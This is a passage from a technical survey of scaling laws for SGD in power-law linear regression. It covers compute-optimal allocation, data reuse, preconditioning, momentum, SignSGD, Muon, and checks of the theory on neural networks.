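| $b < a+1$ | model capacity | $C^{1/(a+1)}$ | $C^{-(b-1)/(a+1)}$ |
| $a+1 < b < 2a$ | distorted features | $C^{(b-a)/b}$ | $C^{-(b-1)/b}$ |
| $b > 2a$ | SGD noise, then distorted features | $C^{1/2}$ | $C^{-(2a-1)/(2a)}$ |

When model capacity limits the loss, the optimal strategy is to train until the loss has nearly reached its floor. When distorted features limit it, the optimal strategy is to stop as soon as they dominate the loss, because adding parameters removes the distortion with less compute than taking more steps. When SGD noise limits it, a different algorithm could improve the exponent. Single-example batches and the largest stable step size are optimal in all three phases.

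All the image data sets measured earlier except MNIST fall in the capacity phase. MNIST's $b$ of 2.5 lies exactly on the boundary at $a + 1$. Under the best allocation, halving the loss multiplies the required computation by about 3.2 for MNIST and by more than 600 for CIFAR-10 with the RBF kernel.

Over much of the range with $a$ below 1, the best model size is again proportional to $C^{1/2}$, whatever the values of the two exponents. Paquette and colleagues connect this with Chinchilla, whose two-term fit implies a size proportional to $C^{0.45}$, or $C^{0.51}$ with the reanalysed exponents. The square root appears in phases with different bottlenecks, so observing it is not enough to tell which bottleneck applies.

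In simulations at the boundary $b = 2a$, with models of 200 to 12,800 parameters, the lowest loss for a budget $C$ fell as $C^{-0.648}$. The predicted rate for $a = 1.4$ and $b = 2.8$ is $C^{-0.643}$. Two ways of fitting the best model size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, against a predicted 0.5. The approximation error and the bias alone would have predicted 0.67 for the loss and 0.48 for the model size, so the measurements favour the full formula, but only by a small margin.

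Exponents measured at practical sizes also drift. Paquette and colleagues found that the slopes were still changing after a day of computation on one A100 GPU, both in the SGD runs and in the exact equations. About 1,000 parameters seem to be enough for an error of 0.05 in the exponent. Closer agreement can take far larger models, especially near a phase boundary. When $a$ is below 1 and SGD noise matters, it takes models larger than they could simulate. A small simulation can also show the wrong trade-off. When $b > 2a$, the noise begins to dominate the bias only after an initial period, so a run that ends earlier appears to be limited by bias. A straight line on a log-log plot over two or three decades is therefore weak evidence for the exponent at larger scales.

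### Label noise and joint schedules

With noisy labels, the same amount of computation achieves less, because more samples go into averaging out the noise. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) adds label noise to the model of Paquette and colleagues and lets both the step size $\eta$ and the batch size $m$ change during training. Progress depends on the effective time, and the noise added per unit of effective time depends on the ratio $m/\eta$, so halving the step size changes this noise as much as doubling the batch size does.

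Most of the noise from early steps decays before the end of the run, so the best schedule raises $m/\eta$ as training proceeds. In the data-limited case, this gives the familiar rate $N^{-(b-1)/b}$ both for $b > a > 1$ and for $a$ between 1/2 and 1. With a fixed amount of computation and $1 < a \le 2$, the best exponent for $b > a+1$ is $(b-1)/(2b-a)$. For $a = 1.4$ and $b = 2.8$, this exponent is 0.43, compared with 0.64 when there is no label noise, so halving the excess risk takes five times as much computation instead of three.

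There are two ways to raise the ratio of batch size to step size. Shrinking the step size at a fixed batch size takes a number of steps proportional to $N$. Bordelon and Mori show that one can instead hold the step size at its largest stable value and increase the batch size as $(1 - t/T)^{-(1 - 1/(2a))}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For $b > a$, the run then needs only about $N^{a/b}$ steps to reach the same test error. With $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and a million samples, that is roughly 10,000 steps, which saves a lot of time if the hardware can process a batch in parallel. If $b < a$, the run needs as many steps as possible, and larger batches don't reduce that number in this scaling.

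Wang, Liu and Chen trained language models with 124 and 300 million parameters by plain SGD to test the role of the ratio $m/\eta$. Schedules that reached the same ratio by changing either the step size or the batch size gave different loss curves when plotted against steps, but nearly identical ones when plotted against effective time. A seven-parameter curve based on the linear theory, fitted to a run with one schedule, predicted the loss under another schedule without refitting. On three text data sets, the fitted decay of the noise's effect during training corresponds to $a$ between 0.95 and 1.02. This estimate is indirect, because it does not use a measured covariance. In the theory of Paquette and colleagues, the best model size near $a = 1$ is close to $C^{1/2}$.

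### When reusing data helps

When data are scarce and computation is plentiful, SGD can go through the same samples several times. This helps mainly when $b < a$, because stability then limits a single pass to a step size that is too small.

In the earlier example with $a = 2$, $b = 1.5$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 10,000 samples, the step size cannot exceed 0.152. Direction 200 has a signal of $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$, more than three times the error of $\sigma^2/N = 10^{-4}$ that estimating its coefficient adds, so the samples contain enough information to learn it. But its eigenvalue is only $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and one pass moves the weight about 4 per cent of the way to its true value. Most of the prediction error along this direction remains, so the next pass moves the weight about another 4 per cent. Extra passes extend the effective time, which one pass limits to 1,520.

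Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, prove how far this can go. They train the randomly projected model with $L$ steps, each on a sample drawn at random from the same $N$. For $b \le a$ and $L$ up to about $N^{a/b}$, the excess risk is of order

$$M^{-(b-1)} + L^{-(b-1)/a},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Reused samples thus reduce the error at the same rate as fresh ones until the number of passes reaches about $N^{a/b-1}$. The excess risk of a sufficiently large model is then of order $N^{-(b-1)/b}$, compared with $N^{-(b-1)/a}$ after one pass. For the CIFAR-10 estimates with the polynomial kernel, halving the excess risk would take about 50 times as many samples instead of 140 times.

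The limit comes from label noise. A repeated sample has the same noise each time, so every pass pulls the weights towards the same slightly wrong values. Lin, Wu and Bartlett find a variance of order $\min\{M, (\eta L)^{1/a}\}/N$, which grows with the number of steps because SGD fits more directions from the same number of samples. At $L \approx N^{a/b}$ the variance is about as large as the bias, and further passes fit more noise than signal. After about $N^a$ steps, SGD has fitted as many directions as there are samples, and the variance is as large as the label noise.

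In the example with $b = 1.5$, stopping after about 200 passes is best and lowers the excess risk from 0.30 to roughly 0.12. In the running example, with $b = a = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, about nine passes lower it from 0.028 to roughly 0.016. This gain does not grow with the data set, because one pass already achieves the best exponent when $b = a$. Reusing data also does not improve the rate when $b > a$.

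A small model also benefits less from extra passes. If $M$ is below about $N^{1/b}$, the approximation error is the largest term after enough steps, and training for longer than $M^a$ steps does not reduce the error further. The variance then stops growing at $M/N$, so the extra passes waste computation but do little harm.

The proof compares SGD with gradient descent on the whole data set and bounds the additional error from drawing samples at random. For $b \le a$, this error does not change the order of the result if the initial step size is at most about $1/\log N$. In practice, people usually go through a shuffled data set in order instead of drawing samples independently. Lin, Wu and Bartlett used a fixed order in their simulations, with $a = 2$, $b = 1.5$, 1,000 parameters and 10,000 directions. The fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for the best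 number of passes.

For a fixed amount of computation $C$, reusing data also reduces the number of different samples needed from $C^{a/(a+1)}$ to $C^{b/(a+1)}$. The best model size is still $C^{1/(a+1)}$ and the best number of steps is still $C^{a/(a+1)}$. With $a = 2$, $b = 1.5$ and $C = 10^{12}$, the run needs about a million different samples instead of 100 million, up to constants and logarithms.

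### Reuse without label noise

Even with exact labels, reusing data can stop helping if the data set lacks some directions. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, study inputs that each have a single nonzero coordinate, somewhat like single words drawn from a vocabulary. Coordinate $i$ appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-(a-c)}$ and has squared size $i^{-c}$, so its variance falls as $i^{-a}$. All true weights have the same typical size, which makes $b = a$.

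A data set of $N$ samples usually contains only the coordinates up to about $N^{1/(a-c)}$, and the model cannot learn the others however many passes it makes. $K$ passes fit the coordinates up to about $(KN)^{1/a}$. The two limits meet at $K \approx N^{c/(a-c)}$ passes, and Yan and colleagues prove that each repeated pass up to that point helps nearly as much as a pass over new data. The number of useful passes therefore grows with the size of the data set. In simulations with $a = 4.5$ and $c = 1$, the fitted exponent was 0.279, close to the predicted $2/7$. This is also a case with $b = a$ in which reuse improves the rate, because exact labels leave no variance to offset the gain.

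They found the same tendency in a language model with 0.3 billion parameters, which they trained for 100 passes on data sets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens (word fragments). For about the first five passes, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. With a billion tokens, the value of repeated text fell to three quarters of the value of new text at about 5.2 passes, and this number of passes rose with the logarithm of the data set size. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had assumed in an earlier formula that the value of a repeated pass does not depend on the size of the data set.

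The five data sets cover only a factor of ten in size, too narrow a range to distinguish a logarithm from a small power. These runs also used a constant step size, which affects the comparison. Yan and colleagues show, for finitely many directions and noisy labels, that constant-step SGD can benefit from about $\log N$ passes. If the step size decays, repeated passes can improve on a single pass by at most a constant factor, because one pass already averages out most of the noise that extra passes would remove.

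## Optimisers that change the order

Plain SGD fits high-variance directions first because its average step along direction $i$ is proportional to $\lambda_i$. Many widely used optimisers transform the gradient before each step, and some of these transformations speed up the low-variance directions relative to the rest. The simplest transformation, multiplying the gradient by a power of $H$, has an exact solution.

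### Multiplying the gradient by a power of $H$

Preconditioning means multiplying each gradient by a matrix before the step. With the matrix $H^{-p}$, the SGD update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w \cdot x)\,H^{-p}x .$$

Along direction $i$, this multiplies the step by $\lambda_i^{-p}$, which is largest where the inputs vary least. Now rescale the inputs to $z = H^{-p/2}x$ and the weights to $v = H^{p/2}w$. The prediction $w \cdot x$ equals $v \cdot z$, and multiplying both sides of the update by $H^{p/2}$ gives

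$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(y - v \cdot z)\,z .$$

This is plain SGD on the inputs $z$, whose variance along direction $i$ is $\lambda_i^{1-p} \propto i^{-a(1-p)}$. The signal does not change, because $\lambda_i^{1-p}(v^*_i)^2 = \lambda_i (w^*_i)^2$. So every earlier formula still holds with $a(1-p)$ in place of $a$ and the same $b$.

In the running example, the time constant of direction 100 is 10,000 times that of direction 1. With $p = 1/2$ the ratio is 100. With $p = 1$ all the variances are equal, so SGD fits every direction at the same speed. A value of $p$ above 1 reverses the order.

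The total variance of the rescaled inputs limits the step size and is finite only if $a(1-p)$ exceeds 1. A constant step size is therefore stable in high dimension only if $p$ is below 1/2 for $a = 2$, and only if $p$ is below 0.14 for the CIFAR-10 exponent of 1.16. With $p = 1$, the rescaled inputs have equal variance in every direction, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of directions.

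### When a faster tail helps

Preconditioning with $p = 1/4$ lowers the spectral exponent from $a = 2$ to 1.5. After $N$ samples at a constant step size, SGD has then fitted about $N^{2/3}$ directions instead of $N^{1/2}$. The table gives the excess risk of the averaged weights after one pass, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The step size is a quarter of the reciprocal of the total variance, or 0.152 without preconditioning and 0.096 with it.

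| $b$ | Preconditioner | Rate | $N = 10^4$ | $N = 10^6$ | $N = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | $N^{-1/4}$ | 0.30 | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| 1.5 | $H^{-1/4}$ | $N^{-1/3}$ | 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | none | $N^{-1/2}$ | 0.028 | 0.0028 | 0.00028 |
| 2 | $H^{-1/4}$ | $N^{-1/3}$ | 0.017 | 0.0019 | 0.00032 |

For $b = 1.5$, where one pass of plain SGD is too short, preconditioning brings the rate up to the optimal $N^{-1/3}$.

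For $b = 2$, plain SGD already has the optimal rate. With $10^8$ samples, the preconditioned run fits about 45,000 directions, although only about 10,000 have a signal above $\sigma^2/N$, the error that label noise adds per fitted direction. Fitting the others increases the error from noise and slows the rate to $N^{-1/3}$. The preconditioned run still has lower error until about 34 million samples because its bias is smaller. With ten times as much label noise, it has no advantage at any sample size.

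If the step size $\eta$ shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, the preconditioned run with $b = 2$ recovers the $N^{-1/2}$ rate. Above about 48,000 samples, its excess risk is $1.67/\sqrt{N}$, compared with $2.78/\sqrt{N}$ for plain SGD at its largest safe step size. The slower rate in the table comes from training the faster tail directions for too long.

Speeding up the tail therefore improves the one-pass rate only when $b$ is below $a$. Setting $p = 1 - b/a$ makes the new spectral exponent equal to $b$, and this choice is always stable because $b$ exceeds 1. For CIFAR-10 with the polynomial kernel, this gives $p = 0.2$, and one preconditioned pass reaches the same rate as repeated plain passes with less computation. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, where $b$ is above $a$, preconditioning can improve only the constant.

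If training can run as long as needed, preconditioning reduces the number of steps without changing the best rate. Batch gradient descent needs an effective time of about $N^{a/b}$ to reach that rate. For $a = 2$, $b = 1.5$ and 10,000 samples, that is about 215,000, ignoring constants, and preconditioning with $H^{-1/4}$ reduces it to 10,000. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, proved a similar result for kernel regression, where a preconditioner between the identity (no preconditioning) and $H^{-1}$ reaches the optimal rate in far fewer steps than gradient descent.

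### Estimating $H$, and training to the end

In practice $H$ is unknown. *Improving Implicit Regularization of SGD with Preconditioning for Least Square Problems* (2024) assumes a sample large enough for the estimated eigenvectors to match the true ones. Mixing between neighbouring eigenvectors does little harm, because their eigenvalues are nearly equal and $H^{-p}$ scales them almost equally. The zero eigenvalues of a covariance estimated from a small sample are a bigger problem, because their negative powers are infinite. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue avoids this but limits how much preconditioning speeds up the tail.

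The solution also depends on which examples are used to estimate the covariance. Amari and colleagues studied linear models with more parameters than examples, trained until they fit the training labels exactly. If the preconditioner is computed from the training inputs alone, the weights stay in the span of those inputs, so training reaches the same solution as plain gradient descent. Only the true covariance, or an estimate from extra unlabelled inputs, leads to a different solution.

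With the true $H^{-1}$, that solution has the lowest possible variance, $\sigma^2/(d/n - 1)$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ examples. With eleven parameters per example, this is a tenth of the label-noise variance. This low variance is consistent with the one-pass result, in which preconditioning adds noise, because a model that fits every label exactly also fits all the noise, whatever the optimiser. Among the exact fits, preconditioning with $H^{-1}$ selects the function with the smallest average squared output on new inputs, so the fitted noise affects predictions least.

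Plain gradient descent has lower bias than preconditioning with $H^{-1}$ when the true weights have no preferred direction, but higher bias when the target lies mainly in low-variance directions. These formulas require eigenvalues bounded away from zero, so they do not cover an infinite power law.

### Acceleration

Momentum adds a running average of past gradients to each step. Along a slow direction, the error keeps the same sign for thousands of steps, so the gradients add up while part of their noise cancels.

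The usual form of momentum, with a fixed averaging window, does not change the rates. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues proved in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) that it gives the same exponents as plain SGD with a larger step size, and that the same stability limit applies to that larger step size. With the common momentum coefficient of 0.9, each gradient eventually counts ten times, so the step size has to be correspondingly smaller.

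Nesterov acceleration uses an ordinary step size $\delta$ and a longer step size $\gamma$ for the part that accumulates past gradients. Li, Deng and colleagues bounded the excess risk of accelerated SGD direction by direction in *Risk Bounds of Accelerated SGD for Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2023). The cutoff is the last direction with $\lambda_i \ge 1/((\gamma + \delta)N)$, compared with $1/(\delta N)$ for plain SGD, where $N$ is the number of averaged steps. In their experiments, with $\lambda_i = i^{-2}$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $N = 500$, $\gamma$ was about 0.53, so the cutoff is 17 for accelerated SGD and 7 for plain SGD.

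The leading directions lose speed in exchange. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the average error in that setup.

| Direction with the initial error | Plain SGD | Accelerated SGD | Lower measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.937 | plain |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.975 | about equal |
| 20 | 0.99975 | 0.9992 | accelerated |

Along direction 1, the accumulated past gradients push the weight past its target, so the error oscillates and dies out more slowly. Along direction 20, the error dies out faster, with its time constant falling from 4,000 steps to about 1,250.

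Li, Deng and colleagues also found that accelerated SGD always has a larger variance than SGD, as expected from its larger cutoff. They conclude that acceleration improves test error only if the main signal lies in low-variance directions and the noise is small. According to *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025), one-pass SGD is optimal up to logarithmic factors for $b \ge a$, and SGD with momentum is optimal for a range of harder targets.

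To change the exponent, the memory has to lengthen as training proceeds. The schedule of Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, called DANA, averages over a window proportional to the number of steps taken so far and shrinks the momentum step size as $t^{-1/a}$. Its effective time then grows as

$$\tau \propto t^{\,2 - 1/a},$$

or $t^{1.5}$ for $a = 2$. With the recommended settings, 10,000 steps on the spectrum of the running example give an effective time about 19 times as long as the same steps without momentum, and the cutoff moves out about fourfold. A model with $M$ parameters reaches its error floor after about $M^{a^2/(2a-1)}$ steps instead of $M^a$. For $a = 2$ and 1,000 parameters, that is 10,000 steps instead of a million, before constants.

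These results assume exact labels and $a > 1$. It is unknown whether any such schedule beats the exponents of SGD for $a$ below 1. If the momentum step size shrinks more slowly than $t^{-1/a}$, training eventually diverges, and if it shrinks as $1/t$, the improvement over SGD disappears. Small recurrent language models (LSTMs) behaved the same way. They diverged with a decay exponent below 0.6, their loss fell with a better exponent than under SGD between 0.6 and 0.9, and they matched SGD from 1.0 on. The best decay exponent was about 0.7, which corresponds to $a \approx 1.4$, though nobody measured $a$ for these networks.

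Ferbach and colleagues combined this schedule with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. On models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the combination reached the same loss as AdamW alone with up to 40 per cent better compute efficiency, and the gain persisted as the models grew.

### Sign-based updates

SignSGD replaces every entry of the gradient with its sign, so each weight moves by the same amount at every step. Theorists use it as a simpler stand-in for Adam, which divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size.

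How taking the sign of each gradient entry affects the order depends on the coordinates in which the program stores the weights. The typical size of an entry is proportional to the standard deviation of its input coordinate, and taking the sign effectively divides the entry by that size. If the eigenvectors of $H$ align with the coordinate axes, the average step along direction $i$ is therefore proportional to $\lambda_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i} = \sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which is preconditioning with $p = 1/2$. If the eigenvectors point in random directions, each coordinate mixes all of them and has about the same variance, so the division does not change the order.

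*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) analyses the second situation, with power-law inputs that pass through a random projection to $M$ features. High-variance directions still come first, but two things change. The first is speed. Because the sign discards the size of the prediction error, steps do not shrink as the loss $L$ falls, and the effective time grows as the sum of $1/\sqrt{L}$ over the steps. A bias that falls as $N^{-x}$ under SGD falls as $N^{-2x/(2-x)}$ under SignSGD. In the running example, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

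SignSGD also changes the noise. Under SGD with exact labels, the scatter fades as the loss falls. Under SignSGD with a constant step size $\eta$, it settles at a floor proportional to $\eta^2 M$ for $a > 1$, so larger models need smaller steps. After choosing the best step size and model size for each amount of computation $C$, Kim and colleagues found the same exponents for SignSGD as for SGD when $b < 2a$. SignSGD does better when $b > 2a$, where leftover scatter limits SGD. For $a = 1.4$ and $b = 3$, the loss falls as $C^{-0.67}$ under SignSGD, compared with $C^{-0.64}$ under SGD.

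Decaying the step size at the end of the run gives a further gain for slowly decaying targets. For $a = b = 2$, it raises SignSGD's exponent from 0.333 to 0.353 but does not improve SGD's. None of the image data sets has $b > 2a$, so on similar data any large advantage of sign-based methods would have to come from constants, the schedule or eigenvectors aligned with the coordinates. Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam has the same exponents as SignSGD, and one set of simulations was consistent with this.

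### Muon

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 both use variants of it. Any gradient matrix $G$ has a singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are paired directions in the output and input spaces, and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the strength of each pair. Muon updates the weights by $UV^\top$, which gives every pair the same strength. In practice, it approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition.

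*Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) shows that with large batches Muon acts like $p = 1/2$, so some of the order remains, unlike with $p = 1$. The paper studies linear regression with an $N \times N$ weight matrix and a power-law covariance on one side of the matrix. Here $N$ is the width of the matrix, not the number of samples. Along direction $i$, the average gradient is proportional to $\lambda_i$, but the random part of a batch gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and usually much larger. Muon divides by the total size, so its average step is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Unlike SignSGD, it does this whatever the orientation of the eigenvectors.

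The batch has to be large enough to show every direction. Momentum with coefficient $\beta$ raises the effective batch size to

$$B_{\text{eff}} = B\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta},$$

which for $\beta = 0.9$ is 19 times the actual one. When $B_{\text{eff}}$ is at least about $N$, Muon acts on the whole spectrum. Below that, for $a > 1$, it speeds up only about the first $B_{\text{eff}}$ directions. Without momentum, the later ones keep the SGD speed, proportional to $\lambda_i$. A batch of 64 examples on a matrix of width 1,000 would therefore change the order only among roughly the first 64 directions.

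*Phases of Muon* also compares the number of steps that Muon and SignSGD need to reach a given loss. The labels are exact, batches contain at least $N$ examples, the eigenvectors point in random directions, and each method uses the constant step size that gives it the same final noise floor. The results depend on $a$ and $b$:

| Exponents | Faster method |
|---|---|
| $a > 2$, $b < 2a+1$ | Muon |
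| $a > 2$, $b > 2a+1$ | equal up to a constant |
| $1 < a < 2$, $b < 3a-1$ | SignSGD for a modest target loss, Muon for a low one |
| $1 < a < 2$, $b > 3a-1$ | SignSGD |
| $a < 1$, $b > a+1$ | SignSGD |
| $a < 1$, $b < a+1$ | SignSGD, or equal for losses below $N^{-(b-1)}$ |

The solvable case explains why $a = 2$ is a boundary. Preconditioning with $p = 1/2$ turns the exponent $a$ into $a/2$, and a constant step size stays stable in high dimension only if $a/2$ exceeds 1. Below $a = 2$, Muon has to reduce its step size as the matrix grows, which offsets its faster fitting of the tail. For $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, where Muon doesn't need this reduction, the number of steps needed to reach loss $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ for Muon and $\epsilon^{-3}$ for SignSGD.

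All the image data sets measured earlier fall in the third row. With the exponents for CIFAR-10 and the RBF kernel, Muon overtakes SignSGD once the target loss is below about $N^{-0.17}$, or roughly 0.3 for a matrix of width 1,000. With the MNIST exponents, the threshold is $N^{-0.5}$, or about 0.03 at the same width. Neither threshold includes constants.

When all variances are equal, there is no order for an optimiser to change. In this case, with each method at its best step size, one Muon step was equivalent to between 0.5 and 1.46 SignSGD steps for every batch size and momentum.

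### When noise removes Muon's effect

The square-root law depends on gradient noise that is larger along high-variance directions. Chen and colleagues instead analysed the case, commonly assumed in optimisation theory, where every entry of the gradient matrix has independent Gaussian noise of the same size. They proved that when this noise is much larger than the true gradient, the average Muon step is proportional to that gradient, because the noise is equally large in all directions and dividing by its size rescales them equally. Plain SGD with a suitable step size has the same average update, so Muon does not change the order in this case. In a test with an 8 by 8 gradient, the measured gain was nearly the same along every singular direction.

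Batches of real data have more structure, because a batch either contains an example of a rare kind or does not. Chen and colleagues modelled this with a matrix that stores associations of different frequencies. Without momentum, an association that is missing from the batch gets no update. With two associations, there is an exact threshold for the batch size. If the rarer association has frequency $q$, both are learned at the same long-run rate only when the batch contains more than about $0.69/q$ examples, which is 69 examples for a frequency of 1 per cent. Below the threshold, the common association's lead grows without limit.

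*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports a similar dependence on batch size in low-rank matrix reconstruction. Muon with exact gradients and no momentum learned the singular directions in parallel, but small batches restored the sequential order, with strong directions first.

Flattening the gradient partially can work better than flattening it completely. In *Muon^p*, Dong and Sawin (2026) raise the gradient's singular values to a power between 0 (Muon) and 1 (gradient descent). A language model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems using the cube root, solved 48.3 per cent of the validation problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 41.8 per cent using Muon and 46.4 per cent using AdamW. The cube root also beat Muon on a model pretrained with Muon, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers does not explain the result.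 In pretraining, full flattening worked better. A plausible explanation is that pretraining has to fit many weak directions and fine-tuning only a few strong ones, but the experiments do not isolate this cause.

### Targets in high- and low-variance directions

Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, varied both the preconditioner and the target. Their inputs had ten directions, and the label depended on only one. That direction had 100 times the variance of the other nine in the first setting and a hundredth of their variance in the second. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 200 noisy examples for 10,000 steps, multiplying the first layer's gradients by $H^{-p}$ with $p$ between 0 and 2.

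A smaller $p$ gave a lower test error when the label depended on the high-variance direction, and a larger $p$ did when it depended on the low-variance direction. The differences grew with the label noise, as one would expect if the wrong preconditioner makes the network fit noise along irrelevant directions before it learns the useful one. The pattern was the same when a diagonal estimate of the loss curvature replaced the covariance, except that training diverged for the largest $p$ in the low-variance setting.

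A second experiment used MNIST digits with a faint noise pattern that differed from class to class. During training, both the digit, which varies strongly, and the pattern, which varies weakly, predicted the label. All the optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. They were then tested on data where only the digit or only the pattern still predicted the label. Gradient descent did better than the second-order methods, which resemble $p = 1$, when the digit was predictive, and worse when the pattern was. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) similarly concludes that SGD generalises better than Muon on tasks where the dominant features are the ones to learn.

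An optimiser that favours no direction may be the best choice when the later task is unknown. In a third experiment, Yoshida and Nitanda trained a network on one task, froze its first layer and refitted only the second layer to a task whose signal lay at the opposite end of the spectrum. Whichever end the first task's signal lay at, $p = 1$ gave the lowest error on the second task, although it was usually not the best choice for the first.

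## Testing the prediction on neural networks

For a linear model, the average error along direction $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i\tau}$. A neural network may not follow this formula, because its output is not linear in its weights and its features change during training. We can check by recording the error along each direction at several checkpoints and comparing it with the formula.

### The checkpoint test

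First choose the features, for example the pixels of an image or the network's gradients at initialisation. Compute the eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance before training, and keep them fixed for the whole run. Then set aside $n$ probe examples that training never uses. At each checkpoint, use the same probe examples to estimate

$$c_i(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_\tau(x))\,(u_i \cdot x)\big],$$

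where $x$ stands for the features and $f_\tau$ for the network's prediction at effective time $\tau$. For a linear model, $c_i$ equals $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,(w^*_i - w_i)$, so $c_i^2$ is the excess risk from direction $i$ and $c_i^2/\lambda_i$ is the squared weight error. For a nonlinear network, $c_i^2$ is the amount by which the best linear correction along direction $i$ would lower the risk.

The linear theory predicts $c_i(\tau)/c_i(0) = e^{-\lambda_i\tau}$. If we plot minus the logarithm of this ratio against $\lambda_i\tau$, the points from all directions and checkpoints should lie on one line of slope 1. If they lie on one line with a different slope, the effective step size differs from $\eta$. Momentum causes this, and so does software that differentiates the full squared error instead of half of it, which makes every step twice as large. If the directions fall on separate lines, their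 variances alone do not determine how fast the network fits them.

Sampling noise limits the test as it limits the estimate of $b$. With 10,000 probe examples and a remaining risk of 1, the test can follow fewer than 100 directions of the running example. The total risk minus the sum of the $c_i^2$ is also worth tracking, because no linear predictor on the chosen features can remove this part. If it falls during training, the network is learning something the linear theory does not cover.

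Finally, it helps to report the remaining error both with each direction weighted by its variance and with all directions counted equally. For the first 100 directions of the running example, the two sums give very different impressions of the same weights.

| Steps | Variance-weighted error left | Unweighted error left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 2% |

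### Wide networks on images

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory by comparing predicted and simulated total test loss. Their first model used 4,000 random ReLU features to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They measured the feature covariance and the target's component along each of its eigenvectors, then computed the expected loss from the recursion for the squared errors. The predicted curves closely matched the simulated ones for ReLU and tanh features, for several step sizes and batch sizes, and for noisy labels.

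They then trained all the layers of ReLU networks with 500 units per layer on the full MNIST data. The relevant features here are the gradients at initialisation, whose spectrum they computed for infinitely wide networks on 10,000 images. Deeper networks had a smaller $a$ and nearly the same signal, so the theory predicts that their loss falls faster, as it did. On CIFAR-10, the target's signal fell off faster along the directions of a convolutional network than along those of a fully connected one. The convolutional network's loss also fell more steeply. In both cases the measured slopes matched $(b-1)/a$.

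These results support the sum over directions, but a matching slope does not determine which directions the network has fitted. For example, $a = b = 2$ and $a = 1.2$, $b = 1.6$ both give a slope of 0.5, yet at $\tau = 1{,}000$ SGD has fitted 31 directions in the first case and 316 in the second. The networks were also wide enough to stay close to their linear approximation, where the theory is most likely to hold.

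### High- and low-variance directions in an image generator

Ahamed, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Flow Matching*, measured errors along individual directions. Flow matching is a way to train image generators. The network receives mixtures of random noise and data, and learns by squared-error regression how a mixture should move to become data. If the mixture is $(1-t)$ times the noise plus $t$ times the data, and the noise has variance 1, the variance along direction $i$ is

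$$(1-t)^2 + t^2\lambda_i .$$

For two data directions with variances of 1 and 0.0001, the mixture variances differ by a factor of 2 at $t = 0.5$, 81 at $t = 0.9$ and about 5,000 at $t = 0.99$. The best prediction for Gaussian data is linear in the mixture, so the linear theory applies. It predicts the largest differences in learning speed near the data end.

Ahamed and colleagues compressed MNIST digits to 64 numbers each and trained a convolutional network to generate them. At each checkpoint, they measured how the network's output changed when they shifted the input slightly along each eigenvector. They compared this response with that of the best linear map for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. They then averaged the squared differences over the eight highest-variance directions and, separately, over the eight lowest, without weighting by variance.

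The error along the eight highest-variance directions fell quickly to a low plateau. The error along the eight lowest-variance directions fell much more slowly, and the gap widened as $t$ approached 1. Ahamed and colleagues then applied an invertible transformation to the data that made the variances of the directions more nearly equal, and trained a second network on the result. In this network the two errors fell at similar speeds, and the high-variance error stayed low.

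The generated images also improved, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) falling from 5.97 to 2.74. The FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Part of this gain could come from the transformation's parameters, but adding the same number of parameters to the plain network lowered the FID only to 5.42. Whitening the data, a fixed linear transformation that equalises the variances, lowered it to 4.20 without enlarging the network. Whitening is the cleanest comparison for the linear theory because it changes little except the covariance.

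The experiment supports the predicted order but does not test the timing, because Ahamed and colleagues compared two groups of directions without checking the formula $e^{-\lambda_i\tau}$. The best linear map is also only an approximate reference, because compressed digits form clusters and even a perfect network would differ from it.

### Changing only the input covariance

Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained the same networks on the same task with two different input covariances. The networks learned to solve the Poisson equation, $-u'' = f$, on an interval, taking $f$ at 128 grid points as input and returning the solution $u$ at the same points. The eigenvectors of the input covariance are sine waves, numbered by their wavenumber $k$. In one set of inputs the variance fell as $k^{-4}$, and in the other all waves had equal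 variance. Each network trained with Adam for 12,000 steps on fresh batches of 512 examples.

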